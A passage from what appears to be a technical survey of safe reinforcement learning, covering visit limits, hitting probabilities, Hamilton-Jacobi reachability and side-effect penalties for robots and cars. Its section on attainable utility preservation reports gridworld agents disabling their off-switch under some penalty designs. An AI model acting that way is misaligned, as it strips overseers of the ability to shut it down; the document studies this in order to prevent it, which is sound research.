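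Excluding the coin-flipping robot requires maximizing a function that is not concave. Subramani and colleagues give a reward of +1 for each action that belongs to one acceptable arrangement and −1 for each that belongs to the other, then take the absolute value of the expected return. Either acceptable policy gets the maximum score, and the coin-flipping robot gets 0. A designer can solve this problem by running ordinary training twice, once to maximize the return and once to minimize it.

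The half-and-half rule is also fragile. If the robot spends 60% of its steps at one gate, the acceptable policies open a gate on 60% or 40% of steps, and the rule excludes both. Rewards can be fragile in the same way. Abel and colleagues prove that a task may have a suitable reward in each of two environments but no single reward that works in both.

### Requirements about order

Many safety rules have the form "B only after A". Suppose a robot makes trips from a hall to either a cleaning station or a clean room, and must not enter the clean room before it has been to the cleaning station. One policy chooses between them with a fair coin on every trip, so it breaks the rule in half of its runs. Another always goes to the cleaning station first, then chooses it on about 38.3% of later trips. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, the first trip carries 19% of the total weight, so the second policy's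 weighted share of trips to the cleaning station is 0.19 + 0.81 × 0.383 ≈ 0.5, the same as the first policy's. The two policies therefore have the same occupancy measure, although the second never breaks the rule.

Counting visits separately at each time step helps express requirements about timing. *Compositional Planning for Logically Constrained Multi-Agent Markov Decision Processes* (2024) uses such counts, which correspond to policies that may depend on the time. "Be at the charger at step 100" is then a linear condition on the counts. The counts still cannot express requirements about order, such as visiting the cleaning station before the clean room. Suppose there is also a storeroom, half of the robot's runs begin at the cleaning station and half at the storeroom, and half of the second trips go to the clean room and half to the storeroom. The counts at every step are the same whether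 the robot goes to the clean room only in the runs that began at the cleaning station or only in the others.

Adding memory to the state solves this problem. Here, the memory is a flag that records whether the robot has been to the cleaning station. The hazard set is then the states where the robot is in the clean room and the flag is unset, and an ordinary visit limit applies to it. The coin-flipping policy has an occupancy of 0.076 in that set, and the careful one has 0. Reward machines, another of the 17 formalisms, automate this with a small machine that changes state as events happen and selects the reward function.

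Temporal logic can express the rule without a flag. However, "not in the clean room until at the cleaning station" is false for a run that visits neither, because "until" requires the agent to reach the cleaning station eventually. A designer who wants to allow such runs has to add "or never in the clean room".

### Sorting a list of requirements

| Requirement | What expresses it |
|---|---|
| At most 5% of time near people | One linear limit |
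| At most 5% of time in each of twenty rooms | Twenty linear limits |
| Never enter the server room | A linear limit of zero |
| Stay close to a trusted policy's pattern of visits | A convex function |
| Keep one of two corridors free | A function that is not convex, or two separate problems |
| Open exactly one of two gates | A function that is not convex, or two separate problems |
| Clean room only after cleaning station | A linear limit of zero, once the state has a flag |
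| At most five wet steps in every run | A linear limit of zero, once the state has a counter |
| Do not close off options | A limit only after working out what the agent can still reach from each state |

A limit of zero works for "never" because any visit that could happen, however late, adds to the occupancy. The last requirement differs from the others because it concerns states the agent could reach but may never visit.

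### Are preferences for limits reasonable?

The computer scientist Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis holds that every goal can be thought of as maximizing the expected sum of a reward. A limit on how often an agent visits a state on average seems to be a counterexample, unless there is something wrong with wanting such a limit.

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, set out what the hypothesis assumes. They start from preferences over probability distributions of histories and list five axioms. Four are the standard axioms of expected-utility theory:

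- Completeness: any two distributions can be compared.
- Transitivity: preferences don't run in circles.
- Independence: mixing two options with the same third option, in the same proportion, doesn't change which is better.
- Continuity: if one option is better than a second and the second better than a third, some mixture of the best and the worst is exactly as good as the middle one.

Under the fifth axiom, which concerns time, adding the same step to the start of two histories may shrink the difference between them by a discount factor but may not otherwise change it. Bowling and colleagues prove that preferences satisfy all five axioms exactly when some Markov reward, with a discount factor that may vary between transitions, represents them.

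The gate task violates the fifth axiom, but Bowling and colleagues note that adding information to the state can fix this. The rule about the clean room is similar. A limit on an average violates independence and continuity, and adding information to the state does not fix that.

In the delivery robot example, the manager ranks every policy that meets the limit of 0.09 above every policy that doesn't, and ranks those that meet it by return. The manager therefore prefers always going round to always cutting. Mixing each policy with going round, in proportions of one to nine, reverses this preference, which violates independence. The first mixture is still just going round, with a return of 6. The second follows the always-cutting policy in one run out of ten, which meets the limit and gives a higher return of 6.36.

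Continuity fails when that second mixture is the best option, going round is the middle one and always cutting is the worst. Adding any share of the worst option to the best, however small, puts the mixture over the limit and makes it worse than going round. The best option alone is better than going round, so no mixture of the best and the worst is exactly as good as going round. Bowling and colleagues make the same two arguments in an abstract environment, although their two examples are inconsistent about whether one of the histories meets the constraint.

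Changing how runs are scored can't remove this limitation. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025) points out that an expected utility is unique up to its scale and zero point, so no objective can be equivalent to both an expected utility and an objective that isn't one.

Researchers disagree about whether to give up the limit or the axioms. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) calls expected-utility theory an "ideal candidate for reward specification", although the paper is about objectives with strict priorities. Subramani and colleagues wonder whether objectives beyond scores for runs offer much if preferences ought to satisfy independence and continuity. They also report a related dispute in which Silver and coauthors argue that a single reward is enough to drive most intelligent behavior, and Vamplew and coauthors reply that it is not enough to develop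 and align artificial general intelligence.

The case for independence is easiest to see when chance comes from the environment. If the wet corridor is closed at random on nine days out of ten, a robot that cuts through whenever it is open has an average occupancy of 0.09 and meets the limit. If the corridor is open every day, the same robot has to go round in nine runs out of ten to meet the limit. What the robot may do today therefore depends on what happens on other days, even though those days make no difference to someone who slips today.

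For a cleaning budget, though, this is sensible, because the money saved on closed days can pay for the open one. The conflict with the axioms also disappears if the manager treats the whole year as the outcome. The manager can then give a low score to any year in which the total wet steps exceed what the cleaners can handle. With many independent runs, a limit on the average approximates such a score well.

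*Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (2026) suggests restricting independence to chance in the environment, so that it doesn't apply to the agent's own randomizing. This allows algorithms that reward randomness. The visit limit still violates independence, because the chance in the corridor example comes from the building.

A designer who still objects to average limits can heavily penalize any run that exceeds its allowance, rather than going back to a penalty per step. This penalty scores whole runs, so it satisfies independence and continuity, and the agent can optimize it once its state includes the remaining allowance.

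## Ruling out a state altogether

Some states are so harmful that the designer wants the agent never to visit them. An occupancy limit of zero expresses this exactly, but it helps only if some policy can meet it. A delivery robot can always stay out of the server room, but if it sometimes slips, no policy can guarantee that it stays off the wet floor beside its path. The designer then has to accept a small chance that a run enters the hazard set at least once, called the hitting probability. Occupancy limits can control this probability, but only if they are very strict. Reachability methods instead compute in advance the states from which the agent cannot avoid the hazard.

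### From expected visits to the chance of entering

Let N be the number of hazard visits in a run. A run that enters the hazard set has N ≥ 1, and any other run has N = 0. So N is never smaller than a score of 1 for entering and 0 for staying out. Averaging both over all runs gives

P(enter) ≤ E[N]

*A Lyapunov-based Approach to Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Chow, Nachum and colleagues, 2018) proves in an appendix that the probability of hitting a state is at most the expected number of visits to it. The hitting probability equals the expected number of first visits, which can't exceed the expected number of all visits.

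The inequality is nearly exact when visits are rare and short. If the robot cuts with probability 0.0002 at each of 50 moves, it averages 0.01 wet steps and touches wet floor in 0.995% of runs. The inequality is loose when a hazard is hard to leave. A robot that stays on wet floor once it enters averages about 25 wet steps per entry, so a limit of 0.01 expected visits lets it enter in only 0.04% of runs, which is 25 times too strict if the designer meant to allow 1%.

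### Counting only the first entry

To limit the hitting probability exactly, Chow and colleagues add a flag to the state that records whether the run has entered the hazard set. A hazard step costs 1 if the run has not entered before, and nothing after that. Each run then costs either 0 or 1, so the expected cost is the hitting probability, and any solver for cost limits can handle it. The flag has to change after the charge, because otherwise the cost is always zero. (One formula in the appendix has this order wrong, but the transition rule that follows has it right.)

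A designer can also make the hazard absorbing, so that the agent can't leave it. If the run ends after one hazard step, no run has more than one visit, and expected visits again equal the hitting probability. However, an agent that loses a point for every second of delay can then gain by ending the run early, so it may head straight for the hazard. The flag avoids this problem because it doesn't change the rewards.

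In other cases the agent stays in the hazard set for good, like a robot at the bottom of a stairwell. If it first enters at step τ, every later step is also a hazard step, and the weights of those steps add up to

(1 − γ)(γ^τ + γ^(τ+1) + …) = γ^τ

The occupancy of the hazard set is therefore E[γ^τ], where runs in which the agent never enters it count as 0. If the run has a 1 − γ chance of ending after every step, this is the probability that the agent enters the set before the run ends. It can be much lower than the undiscounted probability. For the earlier robot that rarely enters wet floor but never leaves, it is 9%, while the undiscounted probability of entering within 50 moves is 42%.

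A limit on the hitting probability does not restrict visits after the first. If later visits also do harm, the designer needs a second limit, on the total number of visits.

### What a discounted limit guarantees

Most solvers work with discounted occupancy, so a designer may want to know what a limit on d, the occupancy of the hazard set, implies about entering by step T. A run that enters by then makes a visit with a discount weight of at least γ^T. The expected discounted number of visits, d / (1 − γ), is therefore at least γ^T times the probability of entering by step T. Rearranging gives

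P(enter by step T) ≤ d / ((1 − γ) γ^T)

*Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods* (Paternain, Calvo-Fullana and colleagues, 2019) derives the same guarantee. The robot's limit of 0.09 guarantees nothing, because the right-hand side is already 1 at γ = 0.9 and T = 1. The robot that cuts once and then always goes round meets the limit but still touches wet floor in every run.

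If the agent can't leave the hazard set, the factor (1 − γ) drops out and the bound is d / γ^T. To guarantee at most a 1% chance of entering within 50 steps, d must be at most:

| Discount factor | Agent can leave the hazard | Agent can't leave |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.000005 | 0.00005 |
| 0.99 | 0.00006 | 0.006 |
| 0.999 | 0.00001 | 0.0095 |

If the agent can leave the state, raising γ from 0.99 to 0.999 requires a stricter limit, because the effective run is longer and a single visit makes up a smaller share of it. The guarantee also weakens after step T, and halving d extends it by only about 7 steps at γ = 0.9 and 69 at γ = 0.99.

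These limits can exclude policies that are safe enough. Suppose the robot always tries to go round the wet floor but slips onto it on one move in 10,000. It touches wet floor in 0.5% of 50-move runs, which meets the requirement. But it breaks both limits, because its occupancy is 0.00009 at γ = 0.9 and 0.0001 at γ = 0.99. For runs of fixed length, Paternain and colleagues also give an undiscounted limit, which caps the share of hazard steps at 0.01/51, or about 0.0002. The slipping robot's share is about half that, so it meets this limit. A designer who knows how long runs last should therefore drop the discount from the cost, or use the flag.

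### How much reward the stricter limit costs

*Probabilistic Constraint for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Subramanian and Paternain, 2023) bounds the reward lost by limiting visits to a state instead of the probability of entering it. If δ is the acceptable probability of entering, the loss is at most δT / (T + 1) times the multiplier of the visit limit. The loss is therefore small when avoiding the hazard sacrifices little reward or when δ is close to zero.

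If the robot makes 50 moves, with no discounting and δ = 0.01, the visit limit allows an average of 0.01 wet steps per run, which adds 0.004 to a return of 30.6. Under a limit on the hitting probability, the robot can decide at random before each run, with probability 1%, to stay on wet floor throughout. That averages 0.5 wet steps per run and adds 0.2. Using the visit limit instead therefore loses 0.196, close to the bound of 0.2.

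Chen and colleagues conclude that directly limiting the probability of entering the state gives a better trade-off between reward and safety. That is true if safety means only that probability. But in this example, all of the extra reward comes from making the rare bad runs as bad as possible, which few managers would want.

The paper also says that designers have usually limited visits because there was no formula for how the hitting probability changes with the policy's parameters. It derives one, so ordinary gradient methods can train on the probability directly. The flag is often a simpler way to do this, because it turns the probability into a sum of costs.

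### States with no way out

All of these limits count an entry into an unsafe state only once it happens, but the mistake that makes it unavoidable may come earlier. Yu, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Reachability Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a fast car that hasn't hit an obstacle yet but is already too close to brake in time.

Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, a method from control theory, identifies such states. The designer supplies a function h(s) that is positive where the constraint is broken and zero or negative elsewhere. For the car, let h be minus the gap to the obstacle, so that a positive value is the distance by which it overruns. The safety value is the worst h along the run under the policy that keeps this worst value as low as possible:

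V(s) = min over policies of max over t of h(sₜ), starting from s

The feasible set consists of the states where V is zero or negative. From each of them, some policy can avoid the hazard forever.

There is a recursion for V, much like the one for ordinary expected return. The worst value from now on is either the present one or the worst value from the next state onward, whichever is larger. When actions have predictable results,

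V(s) = max { h(s), min over actions of V(s′) }

where s′ is the next state. In continuous time, this becomes a partial differential equation, from which the method gets its name.

Suppose the driver can cut the car's speed by up to 10 m/s each second, and the car then moves at its new speed for one second. Let g be the gap in metres. One can work backwards from a standstill:

- At 0 or 10 m/s, the car can stop without moving further, so V = −g.
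- At 20 m/s, it must first travel 10 m, so V = 10 − g.
- At 30 m/s, it must travel 20 m and then another 10 m, so V = 30 − g.

A car travelling at 30 m/s is in the feasible set only if it has at least 30 m left. With 25 m left, its value is 5, because it overruns by 5 m even with full braking.

When there are disturbances such as wind, the recursion also uses the worst one within stated bounds. A negative value then guarantees safety against every disturbance within those bounds, provided the model and the bounds are right.

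These methods can handle tasks other than avoiding a hazard. *Extending and Unifying the Fundamental Tasks of Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Hirsch, Sharpless et al., 2026) lists five standard tasks, including reaching a target by a deadline, and defines a more general task that covers them all. The choice of task matters because a car can satisfy "avoid" by staying parked forever. The standard "reach-avoid" task requires progress, but its constraint ends as soon as the agent reaches the target, so it would allow a robot to deliver a parcel and then drive down a staircase it was supposed to avoid.

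### A maximum over time and a sum over time

Occupancy adds up hazard steps, so a disaster that lasts only one step can contribute very little. The car at 25 m and 30 m/s crashes at step 2, which ends the run. At γ = 0.99, that step adds 0.01 × 0.98 = 0.0098 to occupancy, so a limit of 1% would allow every run to end in a crash. A reachability constraint rules the state out before the crash, because the safety value is 5 even if the car brakes as hard as it can.

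A maximum, on the other hand, doesn't depend on how often violations occur. A motor that overheats by five degrees once has the same maximum as one that does so all day. The maximum also gives the agent little guidance after a failure. Once a run has had a 5 m overrun, any number of 4 m overruns leave the maximum unchanged. Ganai, Gao and Herbert (2024) note in their survey, *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning*, that minimizing the maximum therefore doesn't guarantee a return to the feasible set. Minimizing the accumulated cost brings the agent back if a way back exists, since costs stop accumulating once it returns.

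### Training under a reachability constraint

The policy that achieves V(s) always takes the safest action, which may mean never leaving the parking space. Yu and colleagues also want the policy to earn reward, so they define V for any given policy by replacing the minimum over actions with the action that policy takes. They then maximize reward while keeping this value at or below zero from every starting state in the feasible set. The agent can do whatever earns the most reward deep inside the feasible set, and has to take the safest action only near the boundary.

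The algorithm trains four networks together, which estimate the return, estimate the safety value, represent the policy and output a multiplier for each state. It doesn't need to be given the feasible set beforehand. If the agent starts outside that set, no policy can satisfy the constraint, so the multiplier rises to a cap and the agent minimizes the violation and ignores reward. If the starting states cover the whole feasible set, any policy that satisfies the constraint stays safe from every state where safety is possible. Training from a single starting state doesn't guarantee safety from other states.

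Yu and colleagues tested the method in simulation:

| Task | Constraint | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object moving along a line | Position and velocity between −5 and 5 | A numerical solution and two planning methods | The learned feasible set closely matched the numerical one |
| Drone following a circle | Altitude between 0.5 and 1.5 | A cost limit, a fixed penalty and two hand-designed safety functions | No violations after training, and near-optimal tracking |
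| Three robot navigation tasks with 76 or 112 sensor inputs | Keep clear of hazards or pillars | A cost limit, two hand-designed safety functions and no constraint | Fewest violations, with similar or better reward |

In the first task, the object can accelerate by at most 0.5, so it needs a distance of 4 to stop from a speed of 2. If it is moving right at that speed anywhere beyond position 1, it can't stop before the limit at 5. One of the planning methods found a feasible set that was too small, so it would have forbidden some safe states.

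The drone task best shows why the size of the feasible set matters. Part of the circle the drone had to track lay outside the allowed altitudes, so perfect tracking was impossible. One hand-designed function kept the drone within those altitudes but treated almost any vertical movement as dangerous, so the drone flew back and forth at one height. The other defined the feasible set incorrectly and let the drone fly above the upper limit. The cost limit and the fixed penalty gave higher average returns over five training runs, but the drone kept breaking the altitude limits.

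This is good evidence that the method can learn a useful boundary, but weaker evidence against cost limits, since even a perfect solver normally uses up any allowance above zero. Yu and colleagues' method also broke the constraints more often early in training, because it explores the boundary instead of staying well inside it. They prove that it converges to a local optimum only for finite problems with predictable transitions and several other conditions, and they acknowledge a gap between those conditions and the networks they trained.

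### How discounting can move the boundary

The recursion for V can have more than one solution, which the car example doesn't show. If c is at least as large as every value of h, then V = c everywhere also satisfies the recursion. An algorithm that starts with this estimate would label every state unsafe and never change that estimate. Discounting gives the recursion a single solution, but that solution can place the boundary between safe and unsafe states somewhere else.

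According to Ganai and colleagues, the most common version, proposed by Fisac and coauthors, is

V(s) = (1 − γ) h(s) + γ max { h(s), min over actions of V(s′) }

A car doing 30 m/s with 28 m left will overrun by 2 m. At γ = 0.9, its value one second later is 0.1 × (−8) + 0.9 × 2 = 1. Its value now is 0.1 × (−28) + 0.9 × 1 = −1.9, so the recursion labels the car safe even though it will overrun. At this speed, it mislabels every car that will overrun by less than 3.9 m. At γ = 0.99, that threshold falls to 0.4 m. Yu and colleagues train with this version, so a designer who adopts their method should use a γ close to 1 and leave a margin.

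*Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function* (El-Hajj, Solanki and colleagues, 2026) avoids this error by multiplying each future constraint value by its discount weight and leaving out the averaging. Multiplying by a positive weight can't change a sign, so the doomed car's value, 0.9² × 2 = 1.62, is still positive. The paper proves that the corresponding recursion has exactly one solution and that repeated updates converge to it. One drawback is that the value no longer shows how much room the agent has left. Over an endless run, negative terms shrink toward zero as the weights do, so every safe state has a value of exactly zero.

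El-Hajj and colleagues trained networks on two small problems. For an object that must reach a target, the learned values closely matched a numerical solution. For a simulated car that moves at constant speed and must avoid a circle, the learned boundary matched the undiscounted one well. These problems have only two and three state variables, and the training used a known model of the motion. The proof of convergence covers exact updates, and they leave open whether it extends to neural network updates.

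### When chance makes the hazard unavoidable

A robot that slips on 5% of its moves has no feasible states, because over an endless run it is certain to touch wet floor eventually. If the designer treats slips as worst-case disturbances, the constraint also fails in every state, so it can't be used to compare policies. Ganai and colleagues describe a version for such systems that replaces h with a zero-one cost. The value is 1 in the hazard set, and elsewhere it is the expected value of the next state under the safest policy. This gives the lowest possible probability of ever reaching the hazard set from each state.

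Adding a discount factor to this recursion gives E[γ^τ], which is also the occupancy of a hazard the agent can't leave. The two approaches therefore calculate the same quantity for noisy systems. Reachability calculates it from every state, which shows where the dangerous states begin, while an occupancy limit controls only its average over the starting states.

An earlier method by Ganai and coauthors bases its training objective on these probabilities. Training mostly maximizes reward where the agent can probably stay safe, and mostly reduces accumulated cost where it probably can't, which also helps the agent get back to safety.

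### Hard limits with a budget for soft ones

Forbidding too many states can leave the agent with no way to do its task. *A Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Framework with Soft Constraints for Safety-Critical Systems* (Mballo, Lee and Tomlin, 2025) separates hard constraints, which must always hold, from soft constraints, which the system may break for a limited total time. Like the earlier methods that track an agent's remaining allowance, it adds the time left for breaking soft constraints to the state. Its guarantee covers every run under any disturbance within the stated bounds.

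One of their examples is an airliner that loses its engines just before landing. It must stay between 61 and 83 m/s, and should stay between 66 and 78 m/s to keep a safety margin. The model limits the descent angle to 3 degrees, bounds the wind force, and assumes the landing gear can withstand a vertical speed of 0.91 m/s. With no budget for leaving the recommended speeds, the method finds no guaranteed safe landing from above about 22 m. With budgets of 5 and 10 seconds, the safe starting states include higher altitudes. A rule that forbade speeds outside the recommended range would therefore exclude some states from which the aircraft could still land safely.

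With a budget of zero, the method gives the same answer as ordinary reachability, and Mballo and colleagues confirmed this numerically on a simpler landing problem. The budget adds a variable to the grid on which they calculate the values, which makes the grid much larger. With 100 points per variable, three variables need a million points and six need a trillion. Ganai and colleagues put the practical limit for standard grid methods at about six variables. Neural networks can handle far more variables, but their answers are estimates.

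### Using the feasible set with a visit limit

A designer can also use reachability to define the hazard set, then limit visits to it as usual. The cost then counts states from which a collision is unavoidable, rather than collisions themselves. The car at 25 m and 30 m/s incurs a cost immediately, which gives the learning algorithm more information about the mistake than a cost incurred at the crash two seconds later.

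*Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Collision Avoidance* (Jiang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) does something similar for cars on slippery roads. Its constraint combines the distance to an obstacle with the car's stability, since swerving hard enough to miss an obstacle can make the car spin. The researchers estimate the safety value from recorded extreme driving, turn it into a graded cost and train with PID multiplier updates. In simulation and in a real vehicle, their method reached the goal more often than the baselines and kept larger safety margins. However, it still constrains only the average cost.

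The paper's definitions of safe and unsafe states also disagree about whether the driver can react to the disturbance. A state is unsafe if there is some disturbance for which every steering response fails, which lets the driver respond to the disturbance. A state is safe only if a single steering plan works against every disturbance. Some states may therefore be neither safe nor unsafe, although the paper presents the two sets as complements. Whether the driver chooses the steering before or after knowing the disturbance matters when judging a worst-case guarantee, because it changes which states count as safe.

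Reachability can also act as a filter while the agent is running. Before each action, the system looks up the learned safety value of the agent's intended action. If the value is too high, a backup policy takes over and chooses the safest action. For the car, this means driving normally until the remaining distance is almost down to the stopping distance, then braking. If the learned value is 5 m too optimistic, the car would brake 5 m too late. Ganai and colleagues describe a stricter design, tried on a small robot car, that also checks whether a backup controller can keep the car safe for a fixed number of steps under any allowed disturbance.

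### Choosing between the two

Reachability is worth the extra work when entering a hazardous state even once would be a disaster and some policy is certain to avoid it from every state where the agent will start. The designer also needs to know where the hazard begins and have realistic bounds on disturbances. If the system has only a few state variables, a grid calculation can give a guarantee. If a neural network approximates the calculation, the designer should leave a margin and test near the boundary, where a small error can classify a state as safe when the agent can no longer be sure of avoiding the hazard.

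If no policy can rule out entering the state, it is better to limit how often the agent enters it. When the first entry does all the damage, the designer should limit the probability of ever entering the state, using a flag to record whether the agent has done so. When every visit adds to the damage, a limit on expected visits is simpler and more accurate. Either limit permits some bad runs, so the designer must be willing to accept them at the rate the limit allows.

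Reachability and visit limits can also be combined. For a delivery robot that works near a staircase and a wet corridor, reachability should keep it far enough from the stairs that it can always stop, and a visit limit can control its time on the wet floor.

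## Preventing lasting side effects

Suppose a vase stands on the delivery robot's direct path between two rooms. The designer limited the robot's time on wet floor but didn't think about the vase. The robot drives through it, stays on dry floor and meets its limit. An impact penalty can cover this case because it penalizes the agent for changing what it can still reach or achieve afterwards, compared with a baseline such as doing nothing. After the crash, the robot can never again reach a state in which the vase is whole, so it is penalized even though the designer didn't include broken vases in the hazard set.

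### Relative reachability

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, define how easily an agent in state x can reach state y as

R(x; y) = max over policies of E[γᵣ^N]

where N is the number of steps from x to y under the policy and γᵣ is a discount factor of at most 1. A run that never arrives counts as 0. With γᵣ = 0.9, a state two steps away has a reachability of 0.81. With γᵣ = 1, R is the highest probability of ever getting there.

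The penalty compares the current state s with a baseline state b, which is how things would stand by default. In a world with n states, it is

(1/n) Σ max { R(b; y) − R(s; y), 0 }

with the sum over all states y. This is the average loss of reachability, with gains counted as zero. At each step the agent receives its task reward minus β times the penalty, where β is a weight the designer chooses.

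The robot's world has four states, since it can be in either room and the vase can be whole or broken. Going straight takes it to the other room and breaks the vase if it is still whole. Going round takes it there without touching the vase, and waiting changes nothing. The robot starts in A with the vase whole, and the baseline is to wait. Without discounting, the reachabilities after one step are:

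| Target state | After waiting | After going round | After going straight |
|---|---|---|---|
| In A, vase whole | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| In B, vase whole | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| In A, vase broken | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| In B, vase broken | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Penalty | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

Breaking the vase makes two of the four states unreachable, so the penalty is 2/4 = 0.5. With discounting at γᵣ = 0.9, the penalty for going straight is 0.475. The penalty for going round is 0.0475 because the robot needs a step to get back. The discounted version therefore also slightly penalizes changes the agent can reverse.

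As the previous section showed, the occupancy of a state the agent can't leave is the expected discount on the time it takes to get there. R(x; y) is therefore the highest occupancy of y that any policy could achieve from x if the run stayed in y on arrival. Because R is a maximum over policies, the penalty depends on the occupancies the robot could still achieve, not on the one its policy produces. Even a robot that would never have gone back to room A receives the full penalty of 0.5.

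### Choosing the baseline

The simplest baseline is the starting state, but it can lead the agent to prevent changes that the agent didn't cause. In one of Krakovna and colleagues' gridworlds (small simulated worlds made of squares), a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a hungry customer. Once the customer eats it, the agent can't reach any state with the sushi intact. The agent can keep those states reachable by taking the dish off the belt. The researchers call this interference.

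The inaction baseline is the state the world would now be in if the agent had done nothing from the start. The customer eats the sushi in that world too, so the agent has no reason to intervene. But suppose the belt carries a vase that will break at the end, and the agent earns a reward for taking it off. In the baseline the vase is broken, and many versions of the penalty apply for as long as the vase stays whole. The agent can do best by collecting its reward and then putting the vase back on the belt, which is called offsetting.

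*Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) proposed the stepwise inaction baseline, which Krakovna and colleagues adopted in a modified form. This baseline is the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing in the last step but had acted as it did before then. Once the agent has rescued the vase, the vase is whole in the baseline too, so the agent gains nothing by putting it back.

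The choice of baseline also changes how large β must be. Suppose the delivery robot gets a reward of 1 for each direct trip and 0.6 for each trip round the vase, with γ = 0.9. Breaking the vase permanently clears the direct path, which gains the robot 0.4 per step, or a discounted total of 4. With the inaction baseline, the robot receives a penalty of 0.5β at every step after the crash, so any β above 0.8 protects the vase. With the stepwise baseline, it receives that penalty only once, so β has to exceed 8.

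Stepwise comparison can also miss delayed damage. If the agent puts a vase on the belt, the vase is still whole one step later, and by the time it breaks, the broken vase is part of the baseline. The remedy is to simulate the agent waiting from both the current state and the baseline state and compare the two futures, which requires a model of the environment.

In a deterministic environment, the stepwise penalty depends only on the latest state and action, so it is a cost function like those in earlier sections. For the robot, the cost is 0.5 for going straight while the vase is whole and 0 otherwise. A designer could therefore limit the expected total cost instead of choosing β. In runs of fixed length without discounting, a limit of 0.005 lets the robot break the vase in at most 1% of runs. This cost comes from the transition probabilities, whereas someone had to mark the wet floor by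 hand.

### Testing the combinations

Krakovna and colleagues trained agents with many combinations of baseline and measure. They rated each agent from 0 for the unwanted behavior to 1 for the best, using a score the agents couldn't see. In the sushi world, the agent trained with relative reachability and the starting-state baseline took the dish and scored 0. In the conveyor-belt vase world, the agent trained with discounted relative reachability and the inaction baseline put the vase back and scored 0. The undiscounted version avoided this, since taking a vase off a belt makes nothing unreachable. Agents with no penalty scored 0.8 and 0.98 in these two worlds, so the tests mainly show whether a penalty causes harm itself.

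In a third world, which tested whether a penalty prevents harm, a box blocked the way to the goal. The quick route pushed the box permanently into a corner, while a slightly longer route left it movable. Both routes made the exact starting position unreachable, so a simpler penalty based only on whether the agent can return to the baseline state was at its maximum either way, and the agent took the quick route. That penalty also makes breaking a hundred vases no worse than breaking one. Relative reachability penalizes the corner route more because it makes more states unreachable, and it scored close to 1 with every baseline.

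With the stepwise baseline, relative reachability did well in all three worlds. But the researchers tuned β separately for each penalty and world using the hidden score, which a designer worried about unforeseen side effects would not have. The experiments show that a suitable β exists in these worlds, but not how to find one in a new world.

### Attainable utility preservation

Turner and colleagues replace the states with goals. The designer supplies a set of auxiliary reward functions, which can be random. Let Qᵢ(s, a) be the highest discounted return the agent could still get under auxiliary reward i after taking action a in state s. With nonnegative auxiliary rewards, the penalty is

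λ Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, wait)| / Σ Qᵢ(s, wait)

with both sums over the auxiliary rewards. Each Qᵢ is the maximum of a linear function over the occupancies still available, so the dependence on options is the same as before. With one reward per state and only decreases counted, the measure reduces to relative reachability.

The robot in room A might have two auxiliary rewards, one giving 1 per step while the vase is whole and the other giving 1 per step in room B. With γ = 0.9, the attainable returns are 10 and 8.1 after waiting, 10 and 9 after going round, and 1 and 9 after going straight. The penalty is λ × 0.9/18.1, or about 0.05λ, for going round and about 0.55λ for going straight.

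Because of the absolute value, the penalty also applies when the agent becomes more able to achieve goals. This discourages the agent from disabling its off-switch, which would increase every Qᵢ because an agent that is switched off can achieve nothing. A penalty on decreases alone would not discourage this. In Krakovna and colleagues' test with the inaction baseline, the decrease-only versions disabled the switch and the others left it alone. The researchers add that penalizing increases can also hinder improvements people want.

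Turner and colleagues compared several versions in five gridworlds. The agent had to avoid wedging a crate in a corner, bumping into a person, disabling its off-switch, putting a rescued vase back on a belt, and stopping a pallet on its way to someone.

| Agent | Crate | Person | Off-switch | Vase | Pallet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method, with a model | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Without a model | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |
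| Starting-state baseline | yes | yes | no | yes | no |
| Inaction baseline | yes | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Decreases only | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Relative reachability, inaction baseline | yes | yes | no | no | yes |
| No penalty | no | no | no | yes | yes |

The agent without a model failed the off-switch test because it looked only one step ahead. It could still disable the switch after waiting a step, so disabling it immediately seemed to change little. Turner and colleagues expect that relative reachability would pass all five tests with the stepwise baseline and absolute changes, so the table is mostly evidence about those two choices, not about goals versus states. Surprisingly, about five random auxiliary rewards were enough to protect the crate. The researchers take this as a sign that an agent's ability to achieve one goal is correlated with its ability to achieve others.

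### Larger environments

Exact relative reachability compares every pair of states, which is feasible only in tiny worlds. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019) introduced a much larger test based on the Game of Life, in which patterns of cells grow and die by simple rules. The paper said both measures needed more research before they could handle such worlds.

Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, then tried attainable utility preservation there, with a single auxiliary reward. The agent explored at random for 100,000 steps, and a neural network learned to compress the agent's observations into one number, which became the auxiliary reward. The agent next learned how much of this reward it could earn from each state. Finally, it learned its task, with a penalty for changing its ability to earn the auxiliary reward. Side effects were defined as damage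 to green patterns, which the task reward ignored.

| Task | Reward, compared with no penalty | Side effects, compared with no penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns | Higher | 28% |
| Build patterns among more green cells | Lower | 63% |
| Build patterns while other cells appear at random | 111% | 39% |
| Remove red cells | About the same | About 75% |

A cruder penalty on any difference from the starting state matched or beat attainable utility preservation at avoiding side effects in the three tasks without random growth, though it usually earned less reward. With random growth, agents trained with the cruder penalty typically wandered and earned no reward. So attainable utility preservation helps most in environments that change on their own.

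The reason it works is less clear. The researchers suspect that destroying patterns reduces what the agent can achieve under almost any goal, but they were surprised that four or eight auxiliary rewards did worse than one. As they raised the final penalty weight from 0.1 to 0.5, the agent became more cautious, and at higher values it stopped moving. Most tests used the environments the agent had trained in, but when every run took place in a new environment, one setting still cut side effects substantially without losing reward.

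### Getting the same protection from a visit limit

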